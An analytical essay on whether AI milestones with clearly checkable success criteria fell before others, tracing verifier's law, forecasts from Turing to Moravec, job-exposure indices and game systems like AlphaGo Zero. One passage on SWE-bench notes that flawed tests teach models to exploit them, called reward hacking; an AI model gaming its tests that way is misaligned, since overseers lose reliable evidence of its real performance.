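# Did clear success criteria predict which AI milestones fell first?

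## The claim, and what makes a success criterion clear

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that do what otherwise takes human thought. Researchers have long measured progress in AI by milestones, which are stated levels of performance at particular tasks, such as beating the world chess champion, translating as well as a professional, or proving a theorem that no one had proved. Some tasks, such as chess but not small talk, have a clear success criterion, which is a rule that is fixed in advance and that informed people agree determines whether an attempt succeeded.

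Did the milestones with clear success criteria fall to AI before the rest? If they did, how much does that help anyone forecast AI's ability at work that is hard to grade, such as research on making AI safe? (A milestone falls when the first public, dated evidence appears that an AI system has met it as worded.)

One expectation is that AI will succeed first at checkable tasks. A task is checkable if a computer can score attempts at it quickly and cheaply without human judgement. If the score can only come from people's opinions of the quality, the task is human-judged. AGI Friday's *Like Chess and Go, All of Math Is About To Fall*, a newsletter issue from December 2025, makes the boldest version of the claim, which is that AI will beat humans wherever the success criteria are clear enough.

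The rival expectation is that machines would converse fluently before they mastered games and mathematics. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that no pure chess program would ever beat every human. He thought a program that could would have general intelligence and moods, and might turn down a game with "I'm bored with chess. Let's talk about poetry." Davis revisited this guess in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, after IBM's chess machine Deep Blue had played its first match against the world champion, Garry Kasparov. He judged it refuted, since Deep Blue could beat almost anyone but could not answer the question "What is checkmate?" Davis still accepted part of Hofstadter's point, because Kasparov won that match by stepping outside the game and working out where the machine was weak.

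*Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI* reproduces remarks in which Hofstadter, much later, recalled what had shaken these beliefs: first Deep Blue, then Go programs, then translation, then sensible answers to hard questions, and even poetry. This order roughly fits the first expectation. But it is one person's recollection, and it omits mathematics, which is as checkable as chess and did not fall in the 1990s.

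### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei named the first expectation and argued for it in 2025, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*. He starts from the observation that some tasks are much easier to check than to do. A sudoku, for example, takes much longer to solve than to check. Other tasks can be harder to check than to do. Checking every fact in an essay may take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes a sentence to propose but years to test. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) found some of the same asymmetry in AI systems, whose accuracy at checking was high relative to their accuracy at solving on sudoku and some mathematics tests.

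From this Wei draws verifier's law. The ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Verifiability has five parts:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast checking: a verdict on any one solution takes seconds.
3. Checking at scale: many solutions can go through the check at once.
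4. Low noise: the verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Graded reward (Wei's term is "continuous reward"): it is easy to rank solutions, beyond sorting them into right and wrong.

Wei's evidence is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks (standard tests for comparing AI systems) that researchers have proposed, and that most of these are easy to verify. But Wei grants that it is hard for a test without the first four properties to become popular.

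Read strictly, the law is narrower than the claim that checkable tasks fall first. It concerns how easily people can train AI at a task and doesn't predict dates. It also leaves open whether AI might master a hard-to-verify task by some other route. The claim about order follows only if ease of training mostly decides the date and no other route is faster. The second assumption looks shakier.

The idea is much older than its name. In *The Inversion of Functions Defined by Turing Machines* (1956), John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, called a problem well-defined if there is a test for proposed solutions. With such a test, a machine can solve any solvable problem by trying candidates one after another, which McCarthy likened to hunting for a proof by going through all possible English essays. The search will eventually succeed, but the test doesn't show how long that will take.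 McCarthy wrote that it helps to have some notion of partial success, a way to know when one is close. This is the same idea as Wei's graded reward.

In his Nobel lecture, *Accelerating scientific discovery with AI*, Google DeepMind's head Hassabis (2024) says a problem is suitable for AI if it has an enormous space of possible solutions to search, a clear objective to optimise against, and either plenty of data or an accurate and efficient simulator. Only the second condition concerns the success criterion. If Hassabis is right, a problem with a clear success criterion can still remain unsolved for lack of data.

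### How AI systems learn

Imitation means learning to predict what people wrote or did. Developers feed text to a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values. For each passage, the network assigns a probability to every possible next word, and training adjusts the values to make the actual next word more probable. The usual penalty is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gave to the actual word, so the penalty is 0.69 at *p* = 0.5 and 4.6 at *p* = 0.01. The penalty does not measure whether the text was true, funny or useful. Imitation can therefore be used for any task that people have left records of, including conversation, but it tends to keep the network near the level of those people.

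In reinforcement learning, a system makes attempts, each attempt gets a score, and training makes the better ones more likely. *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* (Lee, 2026) describes how developers put a simulated robot in a virtual world and reward movements that help it get around. The robotics company Figure did this, and its real robot then walked without further adjustment. In self-play, a form of reinforcement learning, a system plays against copies of itself, so its opponent improves as it does.

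An example shows why Wei's properties matter so much for reinforcement learning. Suppose a system makes 100 attempts at a problem and 5 are right. An exact check passes only those 5, and training reinforces them. A noisy grader that passes the same 5, plus one in ten wrong attempts, also lets through 9 or 10 of the 95 failures, so about two thirds of what training reinforces is wrong. If all 100 attempts are wrong, a pass-or-fail check gives the system nothing to learn from, but a graded score can still identify the least bad attempts. Training also needs a great many such rounds, which is easy when a check takes milliseconds but impractical when it takes an expert an afternoon. Developers can replace the expert with a learned grader, a model that scores attempts, but *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) lists large models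 used as judges, alongside human annotators, among the slow and expensive methods that hold training back.

In *Verifiability*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy argues that around 1980 the best predictor of whether computers would take over a job was whether someone could specify it by writing down the steps as rules, as with bookkeeping. Now the best predictor is whether someone can verify the result, because developers state an objective and use training to search for a program that meets it. In Go, for example, anyone can write down how to tell who won, even though nobody managed to write down how to choose a strong move. Karpathy describes this training as practice and sets three conditions for it: the task must be resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (many attempts are possible) and rewardable (an automatic process scores each one). Where a task doesn't meet these conditions,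 Karpathy sees only "weaker means like imitation", or the hope that skill at another task will carry over.

The kind of system doing the learning also matters. Specialised systems serve one task or a small family of tasks. AlphaZero plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) better than any human, but *Scientific American* points out that someone has to set the rules of each game before it trains by self-play. A language model is a neural network that developers first train to predict text and then adapt to many tasks, now often with reinforcement learning. Yao, in *The Second Half*, argues that this combination is a single recipe for work as different as software engineering, creative writing and olympiad mathematics. The order in which milestones fell to specialised systems partly reflects what teams chose to build, whereas language models can develop abilities that nobody had a check for.

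### Rating five tasks

The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon argued that clarity comes in degrees. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), he wrote that a well structured problem has, among other things, a definite criterion for testing any solution and a mechanical process for applying it, but he called the boundary with ill structured problems "vague, fluid". The table rates five tasks on Wei's properties. The ratings are judgements, though there is good data on noise for exam essays.

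| Task | Objective truth | Fast checking | Checking at scale | Low noise | Graded reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weak: right or wrong |
| Go | Yes, for a whole game | Yes, once the game is over | Yes | For the game yes, for a single move no | Weak: won or lost |
| Translation | Partly | Seconds by program, minutes by a bilingual reader | By program only | Fair by reader, worse by program | Yes |
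| History essay | Partly | Minutes | Only with many paid examiners | Fair at best | Yes |
| Argument that an AI system is safe | Little agreement | Weeks, perhaps years | No | Poor | Rough ranking only |

Go's success criterion is less clear for a single move than for a whole game. Simon made this point with chess, where "best move" has an exact meaning in principle but a program has to rely on an approximate estimate of how good a position is. The same holds for Go, which has around 10^170 possible positions. The final score is exact, but it is hard to work out which moves earned it.

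The rating for translation depends on who or what checks the output. A program can count how many word sequences a translation shares with a reference version. This is fast and gives a graded score, but a good translation may share few sequences with the reference.

The essay figures come from *Marking consistency metrics*, a study for England's exams regulator, Ofqual, in which Rhead, Black and Pinot de Moira compared examiners' marks with the "definitive" marks set by senior examiners. The chance that a candidate receives the definitive grade ranged from 0.96 in a mathematics qualification to 0.52 in one in English language and literature. The think tank HEPI's report *1 school exam grade in 4 is wrong. Does this matter?* gives figures for candidates taking three A levels (the English school-leaving exams). About 81 in 100 get three correct grades in mathematics, further mathematics and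 physics, against about 20 in 100 in English language, English literature and history. Still, the chance of landing within one grade of the definitive one was above 0.95 in every subject, so essay marks are noisy but far from random. Rhead and colleagues also note that more than one mark can be legitimate for some answers. Averaging *n* independent marks shrinks the random error by a factor of √*n*, but it takes *n* times as much marking and does not reduce any bias that all the examiners share.

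The safety argument is unusual because the system either will or will not do serious harm, yet experts do not agree on what evidence would be enough to show which. It therefore lacks Wei's first property, which requires agreement. The outcome may also arrive years after the verdict, and a system with a clean record so far could still fail next month.

The table does not give a single ranking from clear to unclear. An essay mark is a more finely graded reward than a lost game of Go, and translation's place depends on which check is used. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) arranges checks on a ladder, with proof checkers at the top, learned judges further down and human research judgement near the bottom. Checks lower on the ladder are less reliable but cover a wider range of tasks. People can also move a task up the ladder by preparing a check in advance. Wei's examples are the answer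 key to a mathematics competition and a good set of test cases for a program. Kim, in *Rethinking verifiability*, distinguishes such cases from tasks that have a built-in check. The distinction matters because an answer key helps a system practise on old problems but cannot be used to check whether it has solved a new one.

### The rule, the training score and the test

People who argue about clear success criteria often mean different things by them: the rule that defines success at a task, the score used to train a system, or the test used to support a claim of success. In Go, the three are nearly the same. The rules determine who wins, AlphaGo trained on wins and losses against itself, and DeepMind based its claim of success on ordinary games, in which AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in Seoul in 2016.

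In programming, the rule and the training score differ. The rule is something like "the software does what its users need", while the score comes from a set of automatic tests. Alperen Keles doubts that two people would write exactly the same tests for the same system. *Veritas* (2026) reports that 93 developers screened 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, and flagged 61.1% of them for tests that could reject valid solutions. If a test is flawed, training teaches the model to exploit the flaw, which researchers call reward hacking.

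No rule defines a good conversation, yet a language model's training on text has an exact score, which is how well it predicted the next word. An exact training score does not make a task checkable. (Karpathy's own examples of verifiable things include the time people spend watching videos, which is easy to count but a poor measure of how good a video is.) The test used to judge success is separate from both the task and the training score. Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* attributes early "passes" of the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human in conversation, mainly to unqualified judges. The bar exam has a clear marking scheme that legal practice lacks, and the same essay notes that the language model GPT-4 passed the exam without the memory and reliability that practice needs.

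### What would count as evidence

The claim is testable only if someone rates each task's clarity without looking at when AI mastered it. Otherwise, "sufficiently clear" can be redefined to fit whatever AI has mastered so far. Given such ratings, the claim gains support if AI mastered checkable tasks earlier than human-judged tasks that people find about equally hard, and more support if the ability came from practice against the check. Deep Blue supports only the claim about order, because verifier's law is about training and, by Davis's account, Deep Blue had no capacity for learning. The claim would lose support if AI mastered a human-judged task well before comparable checkable ones, or if a checkable task remained unsolved for decades while capable people worked on it.

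Money and attention confound the comparison. In a post about a talk at the Sequoia Ascent event, Karpathy (2026) added economics to verifiability as a reason for AI's uneven abilities. A MarketNews summary of the talk gives the explanation as verifiability multiplied by training attention, data coverage and economic value. If companies train hardest on code because it sells, AI's early success at code partly reflects demand.

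Lee instead attributes the order to the gap between a simulated training environment and the real world. That gap is almost zero for Go and large for a law office, so this explanation predicts much the same order as the claim. Housework might distinguish the two. Second Thoughts proposes, as one of its few well-defined milestones, a robot that walks into an unfamiliar house and does the laundry. Anyone can see whether the laundry is done, so this milestone should fall early if a clear rule is enough, but late if progress depends on fast, cheap and realistic practice.

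Loose wording can also make human-judged milestones look easier than they are. The program Racter "wrote" a book of stories and poems that was published in 1984, thirteen years before Deep Blue beat Kasparov in their rematch. If the literary milestone had been "a published work of fiction by an AI," it would count as having fallen before chess, although Second Thoughts considers the book little more than a stunt.

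## What forecasters before ChatGPT expected to fall first

Old forecasts are useful evidence because forecasters ranked tasks before anyone knew when AI would master them. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 is a natural cut-off because forecasters knew afterwards that machines could converse fluently. Few earlier forecasters sorted tasks by how easily a computer can check the result, so we need to know which criteria they used as well as whether they got the order right.

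### Turing: chess or English

In a 1948 report, *Intelligent Machinery*, Alan Turing listed five fields in which a thinking machine might start: games such as chess, the learning of languages, translation, cryptography and mathematics. He favoured games and cryptography because they need little contact with the outside world. A chess machine, for example, only has to see the board and announce its moves. He thought learning a language would be the most impressive of the five, but it seemed to depend too much on sense organs and movement to be feasible.

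In the paper that proposed the Turing test, Turing (1950) was less sure where to begin than he had been two years earlier. One option was "a very abstract activity, like the playing of chess". The other was to give a machine the best sense organs that money can buy and teach it English as people teach a child. He did not know which was right and recommended trying both.

Chess fell long before fluent English, as the 1948 report suggested, but its reason for putting language last was wrong, because language models learned English from text, without eyes or limbs. Turing came closer in 1950, when he cited Helen Keller as proof that education is possible without some of the senses if teacher and pupil can communicate in both directions.

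In the 1950 paper, Turing also argued against relying on scored practice alone. If a teacher can communicate only through rewards and punishments, he wrote, the information that reaches the pupil can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments. A child who had to learn a poem by guessing, with a blow for every wrong guess, would take many blows before learning it. In modern terms, a pass-or-fail verdict on a whole attempt carries at most one bit of information, while a single word to which a network had given a probability of 0.01 carries log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. Imitation can therefore teach far more per example than a check can. This is one reason a human-judged task with plenty of written records might fall before a checkable task without them.

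### Simon and Newell: one deadline for chess and music

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech that he had prepared with Allen Newell, another founder of AI research. The published version, *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958), predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, discover and prove an important new theorem, and write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Simon and Newell also expected most theories in psychology to take the form of computer programs, or of statements about them.

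All four predictions had the same deadline, so Simon and Newell expected no delay between chess, which is checkable, and music, which only people can judge. The speech, quoted at length in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), helps to explain why. It gave three ways in which a problem can be ill-structured: its essential variables are words or symbols instead of numbers, its goal is vague, or nobody has a practical procedure for solving it. Chess is ill-structured only in the third way, while music also has a vague goal. But Simon and Newell believed that heuristics, rules of thumb that guide a search, were about to make ill-structured problems in general solvable. They could already cite a program that found proofs in logic, and the ILLIAC computer at the University of Illinois, whose music a "competent judge" had found aesthetically interesting.

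Two years before the deadline, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus reviewed progress since then in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965). The chess program that Newell and Simon wrote with J. C. Shaw had lost its last official game, in 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved geometry theorems, had written in 1960 that hardly any expert doubted machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory by 1963, but that did not happen. One admirer of Gelernter's program had praised its "new" proof that two angles of an isosceles triangle are equal, but Dreyfus traced that proof back to Pappus, around AD 300. The clear criteria made these failures easy to see but did not make the goals easier to achieve.

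Chess fell in 1997, almost thirty years late. The theorem is harder to date, because the prediction doesn't define "important" or specify how much human help is allowed. By 1972 a program called SAM had solved an open problem in lattice theory, a branch of algebra, with a mathematician steering its search. In 1996 the program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s, without such steering. The music prediction has no clear date, since it doesn't specify which critics, or how many, must approve.

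The forecast was badly wrong about speed, and its wording allows only a weak test of whether it got the order right. In an email exchange about the chess prediction (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), Simon called the four predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said that in an equivalent position he would make them again.

### Dreyfus: can anyone write down the rules?

Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, divided intelligent activity into four areas and gave a verdict on each.

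| Area | Games | Language and mathematics | Patterns | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic | Naming countries by their last letter | Word-by-word translation | Rigid patterns, by fixed response | Programmable |
| Simple formal | Nim, noughts and crosses | Theorems with a mechanical proof procedure | Simple rigid patterns, such as a typed page | Programmable |
| Complex formal | Chess, Go | Theorems without such a procedure | Complex patterns in noise | "Only partially programmable" |
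| Nonformal | Riddles | Translating natural language | Varied and distorted patterns | "Totally intractable" |

Dreyfus based this ranking on whether anyone can write down rules for doing the task, not on how clear the success criteria are. Chess has an exact rule for who wins, but he put it in the complex formal area because the possible continuations multiply too fast for a program to check them all. A program would have to narrow the search as a master does, by seeing parts of the board as promising or threatening, and nobody knew how to turn that into instructions. Karpathy similarly says that around 1980 a computer could take over a job if someone could specify the steps.

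The line between the two formal areas also depended on computing power, because faster computers could count out more. In 1965 Dreyfus grouped checkers (draughts) with nim, as a game that a program could count out well enough. But in 1972 he cited Arthur Samuel's checkers program as an example of heuristics partly succeeding in the complex area.

Recognising varied patterns is a good test of Dreyfus's approach against checkability. Nobody can write down rules that pick out dogs in photographs, so Dreyfus would expect this task to fall last, if at all. But once people have labelled a set of photographs, a computer can score guesses instantly, so anyone predicting by checkability would expect the task to fall early. In 2015, a year before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, a neural network made slightly fewer errors than a trained human labeller on ImageNet, a benchmark of labelled photographs. Checkability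 gives the better prediction for these two tasks, although ImageNet is a much narrower task than human sight.

Translation fits Dreyfus's order only partly. Chess fell nearly two decades before machines translated well, but Go fell at about the time Google introduced neural translation, in 2016 and 2017. In a review of attempts to predict automation, the research group Epoch AI describes a study which found that the value of online translators' transactions then dropped by about 30% in the affected language pairs relative to other pairs. Most of the drop was in routine work, and work that involved adapting a text more freely for a new audience did not decline. Machines had partly automated a task that Dreyfus had called intractable.

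Dreyfus's order held best within the formal areas, where programs succeeded at nim before checkers, checkers before chess, and chess before Go. The border he drew between the complex formal and nonformal areas did not hold. He might reply that he was criticizing programs made of explicit rules, and that nobody wrote the rules a neural translator follows. He left open whether a "child computer" could start with simple responses and learn. But he also argued that no machine could use natural language without a body and the familiarity with the world that a body brings, and language models are strong evidence against that.

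Dreyfus also warned that merely listing the four areas in order was "misleadingly encouraging". He considered nonformal activity more primitive than chess, both in evolution and in each person's development, rather than a harder version of it, just as natural language comes before mathematics.

### Moravec: old skills and new ones

In *The Universal Robot* (1991), the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that the average computer of the time was a million times more powerful than a person at arithmetic. The two were about equal at narrow reasoning, such as chess and theorem proving. The computer was a million times less capable at perception and movement in the real world, and at the common-sense knowledge that goes with them. The idea that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa, is now called Moravec's paradox.

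The usual explanation is that natural selection had an enormous amount of time to improve seeing and moving, but very little to improve algebra. The economist Jacob Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, adds that the two kinds of skill can be told apart by how much people vary in them. People differ little in skills that evolved long ago, such as basic movement, and a lot in recent ones, such as mathematics and coding.

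Moravec's numbers also allow a rough forecast of when robots would have enough computing power. A millionfold gap is about 20 doublings. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every 18 months to two years, closing the gap takes 30 to 40 years from 1991, or until some time between 2021 and 2031. But a robot also has to learn what to do with that power, and there are far fewer records of hands gripping things than of people writing.

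In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, Moravec (2000) expected that computers might soon meet most informational needs while people still did the construction, repair, cleaning and transport. He was right about most of that list, and the main exception is driverless taxis in some cities. He was less accurate about common sense, which he had grouped with perception and movement. Language models learned a good deal of it from text long before robots could tidy a kitchen.

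Housework has come later than essay writing, which suggests that a clear success criterion is not enough without fast, safe practice. A program can play thousands of games of Go in the time a robot takes to mop one floor, and it can lose them without damaging anything.

### The AGI-09 survey: science or conversation

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 participants at AGI-09, a March 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the breadth of human abilities. Seventeen of them were actively doing AI research. The survey asked when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil (aged eight or nine), doing Nobel-quality science, and going beyond human intelligence.

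The participants agreed that superhuman intelligence would come last, or at the same time as another milestone. They disagreed about the order of the other three, which surprised the surveyors. The journal version, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), also reports strong disagreement about both timing and order.

Some participants expected Nobel-quality science before the Turing test. One reasoned that a machine clever enough to pass the test would have to "skillfully hide such mental superiorities". Another thought it would need the same kinds of intelligence as a Nobel-quality scientist and would also have to fake human irrationality, imperfection and emotion. A third pointed out that human minds get bored and wander, so imitating them would hinder good science. On the third-grade milestone, one expert suggested that better language processing might let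 a machine pass the exam without making it as intelligent as a child.

Forecasters who expected science to fall first assumed that someone would have to deliberately build human quirks into a machine to disguise its superior mind. Imitation made this unnecessary, because a network that learns to predict what people write also learns the hesitations, jokes and mistakes in their writing.

None of these reasons concerns how quickly anyone can tell whether an attempt succeeded. Sorting the milestones by the speed and clarity of the verdict would have put the exam for eight-year-olds first, because it has an answer key. The Turing test would have come second, because a judge gives a verdict within minutes, though it is only an opinion. The science would have come last, because the Nobel committees often wait decades.

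Whether the milestones fell in that order depends on what counts as Nobel-quality science. Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold, a specialised system that predicts the shapes of proteins. If AlphaFold counts, science came before conversation, since language models passed controlled Turing tests in 2025. But people chose AlphaFold's problem, designed the system and decided what to do with the results. If AI must carry a whole project from question to discovery, conversation came first, and ordering the milestones by how clear their success criteria are seems right. This is not strong evidence for the criteria's importance, though, because ranking the three milestones by how few people can do them would have given the same order.

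### Scoring every job for machine learning

In 2017 the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell published criteria for tasks that suit machine learning. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2018), these include turning well-defined inputs into well-defined outputs, having or being able to obtain large sets of examples, and having clear feedback with definable goals and metrics. On this account, machine learning works well when people can describe the goal clearly, even if they can't define the best way to reach it. This reverses Dreyfus's test and is closer to verifier's law than any other pre-ChatGPT forecast described here.

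But feedback was only one of many criteria. Others favoured tasks that need no long chains of common-sense reasoning, no detailed explanation of the answer and no special dexterity. MIT IDE's *What Can Machine Learning Do?* (2017) describes the resulting 21-item scoring rubric.

Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock (2018), in *What Can Machines Learn and What Does It Mean for Occupations*, extended an earlier rubric to 23 statements and applied it to the American economy. They used O\*NET, a US government database that breaks 964 occupations into 18,156 tasks and links these to 2,069 more general work activities. Crowd workers rated each activity against each statement from 1 to 5, and the researchers combined the ratings into a "suitability for machine learning" score.

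The five highest-scoring occupations were concierges and mechanical drafters (3.90 each), morticians (3.89), and credit authorisers and brokerage clerks (3.78 each). The lowest were massage therapists (2.78), animal scientists, archaeologists, public address announcers and plasterers. Most occupations scored close to the average of 3.47, with a standard deviation of 0.11, because nearly every job mixes suitable and unsuitable tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues remarked that the most measurable tasks tend to suit machine learning best. Their scores are a weak test of that idea because, in a plain average of 23 ratings, moving the feedback rating from the bottom of the scale to the top adds only 4/23, or about 0.17.

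Later researchers scored the same database for exposure to language models. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2023) built the best-known index, which rates tasks by whether a system like GPT-4 could halve the time they take. In October 2025, Schaal had three language models rate about 19,000 tasks on four features: how much people's performance varies, how much data exists, how much of the skill is hard to put into words, and how much more efficiently the human brain still learns than AI. His index correlates at 0.72 with Eloundou's, but he reports no positive relation with indices from before language models. Management and science are among the most exposed fields in his index.

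Schaal's figures may be weaker evidence against the 2018 scores than they first appear, because his main table is a regression with nine older measures at once. One extra point of suitability for machine learning is associated with 0.20 less exposure when the other eight measures, including Eloundou's, are held fixed, which is not the same as a simple correlation between the two indices. The sign also varies by feature. Higher suitability is associated with more data (+0.51) but less variation in human performance (−0.66). One older measure, which Michael Webb built from AI patents in 2019, has a small positive relation with the new index. The 0.72 agreement with Eloundou partly reflects a shared method, since both projects had language models rate tasks from the same database.

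The older indices do not agree with one another either. Epoch AI compared AI-focused measures from before ChatGPT and found the closest match between the 2018 suitability scores and an index that Edward Felten and colleagues built from AI benchmarks. Each explained only 8% of the variance in the other, a correlation of about 0.28. The other pairs were uncorrelated.

A forecast can only be judged against what happened, so low agreement between indices does not show that any of them failed. Indices can also disagree because some measure whether AI could do a task entirely and others whether it could speed the task up. Unlike the 2016 and 2022 surveys of AI researchers, they give no dates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues rated the machine learning of their own time and warned that the rubric would need updating as the technology changed. Random error lowers agreement further. If it made up half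 the variance in each of two indices, their correlation would be only 0.5 even if both were meant to measure exactly the same thing.

Workplace evidence is a fairer test of the 2018 suitability scores, and their record there is mixed. Epoch AI cites a study of job advertisements in which companies more exposed to AI hired fewer people for the exposed roles. The pattern appeared with the 2018 scores, though less robustly than with Felten's or Webb's index. Epoch AI also looked at case studies of AI in customer support, translation, software engineering and management consulting, which the 2018 rubric had generally rated as less exposed. Felten's index had rated all four highly, as did Eloundou's, although Eloundou had already seen GPT-4. This is a real miss for the rubric, even though four fields are a small sample and researchers probably studied them because AI was already in use there.

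This miss doesn't clearly count against the feedback criterion. Customer support and programming both have results that a company can count, so other items in the rubric, such as the one about common-sense reasoning, may have lowered their scores. The consulting study is harder to reconcile with the criterion. Consultants who used GPT-4 to develop new product ideas, which people then graded, worked 25% faster and scored over 40% higher for quality, but on a business problem with a correct answer, AI help cut the rate of correct answers by 19%. The researchers had chosen the second problem because GPT-4 could not easily solve it, so the comparison is weak evidence about checkable tasks in general. Still, the existence of a correct answer could not help GPT-4, because it had never practised on problems of that kind.

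## Games: search and self-play against an exact score

Draughts (checkers), chess, Go and poker all have a clear criterion for success, which is winning. They still fell to AI years apart, between 1994 and 2019, so a clear criterion was not all that AI needed. Part of the explanation is how each system turned wins and losses into skill.

### Searching ahead with a hand-written score

Deep Blue chose its chess moves by game-tree search. Such a program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on to some depth. An evaluation function then estimates, as a number, how good the position at the end of each line is for the program. The program works backwards from these numbers, assuming that each side will choose what is best for itself. Suppose move A allows replies worth +3 and −5, while move B allows replies worth +1 and 0. The opponent would answer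 A with the reply worth −5 and B with the reply worth 0, so the program plays B.

If each position has *b* legal moves, looking *d* moves ahead means examining about *b*^*d* positions. Alpha-beta search skips lines that can't affect the choice. *Checkers Is Solved* (Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues, 2007) explains that in the best case it examines only about *b*^(*d*/2) positions. With 40 legal moves, which is typical of chess, looking eight moves ahead takes 6.6 trillion positions without alpha-beta search and as few as 2.6 million with it. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so alpha-beta search could cut a nine-hour search to about a hundredth of a second.

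Most of Deep Blue's lines of search stopped long before checkmate, so its choice of move depended on its evaluation function. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how such functions work. People choose features of a position, such as the pieces each side has left or the safety of the king, and the program multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. Deep Blue therefore relied on a graded score that people had designed by hand to stand in for a win or a loss.

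Go was too subtle for this, according to *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games. As late as 2001, specialists expected a champion-level Go program to take many more decades, despite a prize of roughly $1.5 million for beating a strong human player.

### Learning the score from self-play

DeepMind's AlphaGo replaced the hand-written evaluation with neural networks. The version that beat Lee Sedol in 2016 first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved through self-play. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, did without the human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017), describe its training as a loop:

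1. A network takes a board position and returns a probability *p* for each move and a value *v*, between −1 and 1, that predicts the result for the player whose turn it is.
2. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play, favouring moves that have led to good positions so far, that the network considers likely, or that earlier simulations have rarely tried. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates it.
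3. The share of simulations that went through each move becomes a new probability, *π*, which is usually a better guide than *p*. The program draws its move from these new probabilities.
4. When the game ends, the rules give an outcome *z*, which is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. The program labels every position in the game with the outcome for the player whose turn it was.
5. Training moves *v* towards *z* and *p* towards *π*, and the improved network guides the next round of games.

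Training tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* ln *p* + *c*‖*θ*‖²

The sum runs over the possible moves. In the last term, *θ* stands for the network's adjustable values and *c* is a constant. This term discourages very large values of *θ*.

Suppose a position has two legal moves. The network gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 and sets *v* at 0.2, a slight advantage. The search sends 400 simulations through the first move and 1,200 through the second, so the values of *π* are 0.25 and 0.75. The player goes on to win, so *z* = 1. Without the last term, the loss is 0.8² − (0.25 ln 0.6 + 0.75 ln 0.4), or about 1.45. Real training changes the network's weights, but for simplicity suppose it directly adjusts *v* and the raw scores behind the move probabilities, with a step size of 0.1. Then *v* rises to 0.36, the probability of the second move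 rises from 0.40 to about 0.42, and the loss falls to about 1.20.

If the player had lost, *v* would have dropped to −0.04, but the second move would still have become more likely, because its target comes from the search, not the result. The network learns from the results which positions are good. Better judgement improves the search, and the network learns from the search which moves to consider.

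Self-play can produce millions of games, enough for a program to learn which kinds of position tend to win, even though the final score of any one game does not show which moves earned it. Self-play also guarantees some successes to learn from, because one side wins a game of Go however badly both play, whereas a program that is just starting to prove theorems may fail every time.

AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games against itself in about three days. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, using 4 of Google's AI chips to the older program's 48. Silver and colleagues also trained a network with the same design to imitate expert players. The imitator was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within a day. This comparison is better evidence for learning by self-play against an exact score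 than the 2016 match with Lee Sedol, because the version that won that match had started from human games.

AlphaZero used the same loop for chess and shogi as well as Go, scoring a draw as 0. In 100 games against Stockfish, a champion chess program, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million, because its network concentrated the search on the most promising lines.

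### When each game fell

| Year | Game | System | Standard met |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Draughts | Chinook | Took the man-machine world title when the champion, Marion Tinsley, withdrew because of illness |
| 1997 | Chess | Deep Blue | Beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games, with two wins, three draws and one loss |
| 2016 | Go | AlphaGo | Beat Lee Sedol, winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 |
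| 2017 | Two-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker | Libratus | Beat four top specialists over 120,000 hands |
| 2019 | Six-player no-limit Texas hold'em poker | Pluribus | Beat elite professionals over 10,000 hands |
| 2019 | StarCraft II | AlphaStar | Reached the top rank, Grandmaster, but did not establish that it could beat the very best players |

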